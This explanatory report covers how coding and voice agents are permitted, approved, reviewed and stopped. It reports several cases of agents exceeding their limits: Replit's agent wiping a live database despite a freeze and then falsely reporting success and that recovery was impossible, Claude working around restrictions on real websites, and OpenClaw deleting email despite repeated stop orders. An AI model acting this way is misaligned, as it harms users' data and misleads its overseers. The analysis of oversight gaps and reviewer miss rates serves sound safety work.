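A three-second pause is a serious fault on a customer service line, but a developer waiting for test results would barely notice it. The choice of threshold affects the ranking more than Baali and Raj suggest when they write that the order of the versions is stable whichever level counts as failure. In their results, when only levels four and five count as failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 rises from sixth place to first, with 66%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 goes from 19% to 65%. Both followed the rules well but replied slowly. The stricter standard for actions and the looser one for timing seem more appropriate for an agent that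 changes software.

### Long tasks in late 2026

The calls in these tests last minutes. For longer work, the best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish in one hour a task that takes the expert ten.

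Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

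The trend is clearer than any single estimate. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in METR's collection were hard enough for it. In the version that METR (2026) released in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. The analyst's choices also matter more as models get close to solving every task. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

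Some doublings also represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for work that reaches customers. If the chance of failure were the same for every hour of human work in a task, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. Actual models won't follow this pattern exactly, but a model with a week-long 50% horizon could still regularly fail tasks that take a person an afternoon.

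The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives agents complete freelance projects from fields such as architecture, video and game development. It measures how often their work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

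Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. When people graded the work by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

| Test | Result in November 2026 | What counts as success |
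|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | About a human work week | Completing a software task half the time |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) | Work at least as good as a professional's |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | No task up to standard | Work that Epoch would accept from an employee |

Part of the difference comes from how the tests measure performance. The same set of reports can have an average grade of 82% and a success rate of zero if each report is mostly right but has a flaw that would make an editor send it back. METR's horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, rather than a rate like the other tests' results.

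Reliability also depends on the kind of work. Most of METR's tasks have results that software can check, and reinforcement learning has improved models most on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in METR's November update that require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and when models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. The gap also appears within METR's own tests, so stricter graders at Epoch can't fully explain it.

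Epoch found that the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them unreliable at checking whether their own work is finished.

The shop's request would take a developer perhaps an hour or two, and software can test most of it, so a current agent should usually get the edits right. The question of whether the smaller model's answers are good enough for the shop's customers is more like those Epoch's graders had to settle.

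### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

Lemkin said the agent told him it had seen empty query results and "panicked". That explanation may be wrong, but the records were missing. The agent also told him that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

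Lemkin had already caught the agent falsely reporting success. It had filled the application with invented data, which hid faults in the program, and had misreported test results. He could discover this only by looking at the data and the tests himself.

The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no technical barrier kept the agent out of the live database during development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. By itself, an instruction like "Don't deploy until the tests pass" gives the shop no more protection than Lemkin's freeze gave him.

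### Claude's actions on real websites

Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly because the database was his own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers actions that affected outsiders. Claude had access to the live internet in some of the tasks Anthropic gave it, both in evaluations and in the company's own work. It took unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

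In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact of the incidents as minimal. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported.

Nothing stopped the agent's submission from reaching the live site. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions but makes the tests less realistic. The long delay suggests that there was also no check comparing everything the agent did with what its task required. A grader who looks only at the final answer won't see a form the agent submitted along the way.

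The shop could have the same gap even if the developer checked the new settings, the refund rule and the quality of the answers. Those checks cover the changes the developer wanted. To find anything nobody asked for, such as a deleted test or a message to a real customer, someone has to read the full diff and the log of the agent's commands and network requests.

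## Permission, approval and responsibility for an agent's actions

A limit such as Lemkin's code freeze is more reliable when ordinary software enforces it, because a prohibited tool call then fails even if the model has lost or misinterpreted the instruction.

### Between the request and the live bot

The first limit is on which accounts and keys the agent can use. An agent that runs under the developer's account can do anything the developer can, perhaps including paying refunds. The shop could instead give the agent an account that can read the code and write to a test server, and give the deployment key only to a separate program. The shop should also keep other keys out of the agent's reach, since OpenClaw's agent used one that it had merely found.

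OpenAI describes Codex's controls as two layers, a sandbox and an approval policy. The operating system enforces the sandbox, which determines where commands can write and whether they can reach the network. By default, they can't reach it. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. In the mode that OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "permissions") recommends for most tasks, Codex edits files in the current project and runs routine commands, but asks before it uses the internet or goes outside the project.

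The agent shouldn't be able to loosen these limits itself. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a settings file inside a project can't switch Claude Code to automatic approval or turn off its permission checks. Without that rule, an agent with permission to edit the project could change the file to give itself fewer restrictions in its next session.

At the shop, the program that holds the deployment key can enforce "don't deploy until the tests pass" by running the tests itself, on a server where the agent can't edit them, and refusing any version that fails. It would also require a person to approve the exact version being deployed. If the developer approves version 42 and the agent then adds a phrase to the refund rule, the result is version 43 and needs a new approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research on "approval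 laundering", where the action that runs differs from the one the person approved. It also points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. "Deploy version 42" looks harmless to a developer who doesn't know that the agent deleted the refund test an hour earlier, so the approval request should list any changed tests.

The remaining layers, logs and saved versions, help the shop find and repair mistakes after they happen. For a spoken request, the log should contain the words as the system recognized them, the task the voice model delegated, every tool call, the approval and the result. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* cautions that transcripts of voice conversations aren't verbatim and says that OpenAI keeps the audio for 30 days. If a customer complains after six weeks, the shop may be unable to tell whether the developer said "deploy" or "don't deploy".

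### Which steps deserve a question

| Step in the request | Can the shop undo it? | Suitable approval |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project and read the settings | Nothing to undo | None |
| Edit the settings and the refund rule in a copy | Yes, by discarding the copy | None, but someone reads the diff before deployment |
| Run the tests in a sandbox | Yes | None |
| Send past customer conversations to an outside service for labelling | No, because another company then has them | A yes from whoever is responsible for customer data |
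| Deploy the new version | Partly. The old version can return, but customers keep the answers they received | A yes to the exact version |
| Pay or refuse refunds to correct earlier mistakes | Hardly | A yes from the person responsible for refunds |
| Delete the saved old version | No | The agent never does this |

The fourth row is easy to overlook because labelling conversations doesn't change the software, so an agent could treat labelling as a harmless part of testing.

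*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends a similar division, in which low-risk actions proceed, risky ones need approval, and some are never allowed. It also advises teams to treat code review and action approval as separate checks, since a developer who approves of a diff has not necessarily decided to release it now.

The shop can also make the deployment easier to undo by sending only 1% of conversations to the new version at first. With 10,000 conversations a day, the new version would handle about 100, eight of them about refunds. The shop would notice if the bot crashed, but a refund rule that misses 6% of refund requests would fail about once every two days, and the shop might miss those failures.

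An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible steps would rarely need to ask. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a classifier that sees one call at a time can misjudge whether that call is reversible, and some of the calls may have been simulations.

### A spoken yes

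Suppose the agent says, "All 42 tests pass. Shall I deploy?" and hears "yes". It may have misheard the developer saying "not yet". The developer may have said "yes" to a colleague offering coffee, or the colleague may have said it. If the agent has just asked two questions, the developer may have been answering the other one.

A spoken "yes" is too short to give a speech recogniser much context, and the τ-Voice tests showed that live voice models can react to sounds that aren't meant for them.

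Under the earlier assumptions, an unwanted deployment takes two hours to clean up and a second confirmation takes ten seconds. The confirmation therefore saves time on average if the chance of a false "yes" is above 10/7,200, or one in 720. No published result suggests that voice systems achieve a lower rate than that in an office where other people are talking.

OpenAI doesn't accept spoken approval in Work, its agent for longer tasks, on the web or on phones. The user must review any action that needs approval and approve or decline it with on-screen controls. The same applies when ChatGPT Voice uses a plugin on those platforms. For the desktop app, where Voice can direct Codex, OpenAI says only that Voice uses the tools and permissions of the selected mode. It doesn't specify whether a spoken "yes" counts as approval, so a company that lets developers direct Codex by voice should test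 this before relying on an approval prompt.

Requiring approval on screen conflicts with one of the main reasons to use voice, which is that people can talk to an agent without looking at a screen. OpenAI lets people continue a conversation while their phone is locked, and start one through a car's display. A driver can ask Work to prepare something, but an action that needs approval has to wait until they can safely look at the screen, and that delay is probably an advantage for a deployment.

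The rule is harder to defend for people who can't easily use a screen or a keyboard, including developers who took up dictation because typing hurts. Accessibility features solve part of the problem. Screen readers can read out a button's label, and phones can press a named button on a spoken command. That command is still speech, but "tap Approve" is much harder to say by accident than "yes". These features only work if the button has a proper label and the approval request is readable as text.

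A voice system could build in similar protection by reading back the action and requiring a specific phrase, such as "deploy version 42 to all customers", within a few seconds and with no other question pending. This would exclude a "yes" meant for a colleague and most misheard answers. It wouldn't confirm who was speaking, so a deployment might also need a key press or a button on the developer's headset. Users who find every approval painful may turn approvals off altogether, which is worse than relying on a carefully designed spoken approval.

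It makes sense for an agent to accept "stop" from anyone in the room, but permission to deploy only from one identified person. Acting on a mistaken "stop" causes a short delay, while missing a real one may let a faulty version reach the shop's customers.

### Several people and one microphone

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in conversations between several people, each with their own goals and permissions. Two to seven simulated participants shared one audio channel, interrupted one another and reacted to what the agent did. In 408 of the 800 conversations, the agent had tools for tasks such as rebooking a flight or changing an invoice.

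A conversation counted as successful if the agent handled every participant's request correctly, protected their private information and left the data in the right state. A stricter score also required the agent to make every tool call in the right person's name and to stay within what the speaker wanted and had permission to do.

| System | Success | Success with no unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
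| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% |

Depending on the system, between 22% and 72% of conversations contained at least one unauthorised call. Many of these conversations still ended in the right state, so checking only the final data would have missed the unauthorised calls in them.

In one scenario, five people discussed a restaurant booking. Avery had permission to look up the reservation, Blake had permission to split the bill by item, and Cameron had no permissions. When Cameron asked about the size of the party, Gemini gave Cameron unauthorized access by looking it up twice in Avery's name. It also tried to read the reservation in Blake's name, was refused, and then wrongly told Blake that it couldn't split the bill either.

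The tools in these tests accepted whatever name the agent gave without verifying the speaker. The results therefore measure how well a model, with no other check in place, can guess who is speaking and what that person is allowed to do. A company could add a login or speaker recognition and have the tool reject requests that don't match the identified user.

Knowing the speaker would solve only part of the problem. In an experiment without tools, Lin and colleagues removed overlapping speech, which raised the success rate of an open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, from 19.4% to 26.8%. Then giving the model the true speaker, addressee and owner of every request raised the rate only to 29.6%. The four systems in the table also succeeded 20–29% less often, in relative terms, with four to seven participants than with two or three.

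All the voices were synthetic, and the same language model, GPT-6 Luna, wrote the participants' lines and judged the results, so results in real offices may differ. The test did not include GPT-Live-1. OpenAI says its Live mode is designed mainly for one-on-one conversation and warns that it may respond when people are talking to each other. Xu and colleagues also cite research on deliberate attacks through speech, which is another reason not to treat a voice as proof of identity.

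### How people answer permission prompts

On-screen approval protects the shop only if the developer reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when judging something they understand and care about.

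In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and they knew they were in a study. People would probably look more carefully if their own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it happened within one set-up.

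*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found people considerably more attentive. Each of 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The third group let through 148 of its 245 overreaching actions, blocking about 40%. The reported differences imply that the first group blocked about 60% and the model about 54%.

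The two studies are compatible if attention depends on how often something is wrong. Yan's study had only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them should have been refused. A developer may see hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one. Yan's prompts also described actions in everyday terms, while Anthropic's testers saw commands.

Standing rules help only if someone is willing to write "never". People in Yan's third group could settle decisions in advance with "allow" or "never", but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the overreaching actions then came back as prompts, and people approved them. Of the 148 that went through, 133 had a person's approval.

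Approval prompts can also be hard to judge, even for an attentive expert. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

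Adding approval prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that the safest policy sends only some actions to a person. The paper didn't study real reviewers, but Anthropic's testers behaved roughly as the model assumes. If the shop's agent asks 50 times about edits and test runs, the developer is less likely to read the question about the deployment.

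Experienced users seem to move from approving each of an agent's actions to watching and stepping in. Anthropic reached this conclusion in February 2026 from data on Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

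That may be right, but not every interruption is oversight. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing context or corrections, and attributed 17% to Claude being slow or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the action has begun, which is early enough when the agent is editing a copy but may be too late when it is deploying software.

A history of approvals is poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may repeatedly click "allow" out of habit or under deadline pressure, so a system shouldn't treat those clicks as permission for the next time.

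### Automated reviewers and what they miss

Coding agents increasingly send approval decisions to a second model. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. It later became the built-in default on all of them, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

According to Anthropic, reading files and editing inside the project need no review. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a model that first answers only whether to block them, and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the case before making a final decision. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't see tool results either, which protects it from instructions hidden in files and web pages, but also means it can't tell whether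 the agent looked up a server's name or made it up.

When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Codex's reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found another way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 prompts.

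Cursor reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. These figures show how convenient the reviewer is for users. It is harder to measure how many bad actions get through, and the results vary widely.

| Reviewer | Actions it should have blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
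| Claude Code | 52 real cases of Claude doing more than the user wanted | 17% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted | 9.7% |
| Claude Code | 24 actions outside the user's intended limits | 54% |
| Qwen Code | 35 such actions | 80% |
| Codex | 84 such actions | 93% |

The last three rows come from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave agents operations tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services, and compared each action with a list of what the user would have allowed. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files from certain experiments. The agent also tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer allowed it.

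These error rates are high, but 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't know the rules would have had trouble too. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating what the user allowed, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8% of the same actions, Qwen Code's missed 20%, and Codex's missed 20–26% in two runs. All three reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence in the request, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

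A stronger reviewing model helped much less. For Codex and Qwen Code, it missed slightly more. For Claude Code, the misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

People tend to keep spoken requests short and are unlikely to list exceptions. The shop's developer could set limits by saying, "Change only the chat bot, leave email alone, and ask me before you deploy." Permanent limits belong in the rules file that the harness reloads.

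Anthropic found that its reviewer missed 17% of real cases, usually because it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a reviewer could mistake "Don't deploy until the tests pass" for agreement to deploy.

The reviewer must also avoid blocking harmless actions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In a session with 1,000 actions, one of them dangerous, it would block about four harmless ones and have an 83% chance of stopping the dangerous one. That is clearly better than asking a tired person to approve all 1,000. Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant confirmation, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own experiment. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which include the shop's deployment. Automated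 review is most useful for the hundreds of smaller actions before the deployment, because it leaves the developer with enough attention to read the one important question.

### The inbox that OpenClaw kept deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to", as Willison quotes her. This had worked well with a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarise the conversation to save space. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction.

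The agent began deleting. Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she ran to the Mac mini where it was running and killed all its processes.

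Yue's explanation, that the agent lost her first instruction, is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the agent ignored three later ones. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports that she had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed something.

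A stop message to a model can fail in several ways. The model may not receive it until the current tool call finishes, and if that call is a script that deletes ten emails a second, a minute's delay means 600 deleted emails. The model then has to treat the message as more important than the task. Even if it does, any other agents or background commands it started may keep running.

A stop enforced by the harness doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The harness refuses new tool calls, ends all running processes and withdraws the agent's keys. Killing the processes on the Mac mini worked as a crude version of this. The harness still can't take back a request that an outside server has already accepted, so somebody has to check what happened.

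According to 3DTested, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command for the plain message "stop". If they were right, her longer messages may have gone to the model as ordinary text. A stop command that requires exact wording would work poorly for speech, because a recogniser could turn "stop" into "stop it" or add a word spoken by someone else. A voice agent should have a separate program that listens for a range of stop phrases and stops the agent without going through the main model. The person must also be able to reach it from wherever they are talking.

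The agent later told Yue that it had violated her instruction and promised not to do it again. The promise didn't change the model's weights or the harness, so another long inbox could cause the same failure unless someone adds a rule that blocks deletion without approval.

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone. An email agent could be allowed to move messages to a folder but not to delete them permanently. The deployment prompt could read, "The old version can be restored in a minute, but answers already sent cannot be recalled."

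### Who answers for the result

Suppose the developer approves version 42, and a customer relies on the smaller model's false statement that a refund is possible. The developer, the shop and the companies behind the models all contributed to the error.

A British Columbia tribunal decided a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares, and it answered that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to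 make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

By that reasoning, the shop is responsible to its customer for the faulty refund rule, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but few are likely to let a company blame its own software. A California law in force since January 2026 similarly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

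*Moffatt* does not settle how the shop and its suppliers would share the loss, which depends largely on their contracts and on what went wrong. If Codex ignored a correctly configured approval rule, the shop would have a better case against OpenAI than if the developer had turned approvals off. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for their employees' ordinary mistakes at work, so the customer would normally have no reason to pursue the developer. Inside the shop, it still matters whether the developer had authority to change the refund process.

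Article 14 of the EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm by requiring that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. They must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. An employee who approves 97% of prompts without reading them would hardly be providing effective oversight. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. The date matters little to the shop, because a bot that answers questions about parcels and refunds is probably not high-risk, although an agent that screened job applicants would be.

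NIST has so far asked questions about agents' identity and authority rather than set rules. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to show how companies could use existing standards to identify agents, limit their access and log what they do. One of the paper's questions is how to link an agent's identity to that of the person it acts for. At many companies, an agent uses an employee's account, so the log shows only that employee's name. If the agent had its own identity, the shop's log could show that it deployed version 42 for the developer and that the person responsible for refunds had approved the deployment.
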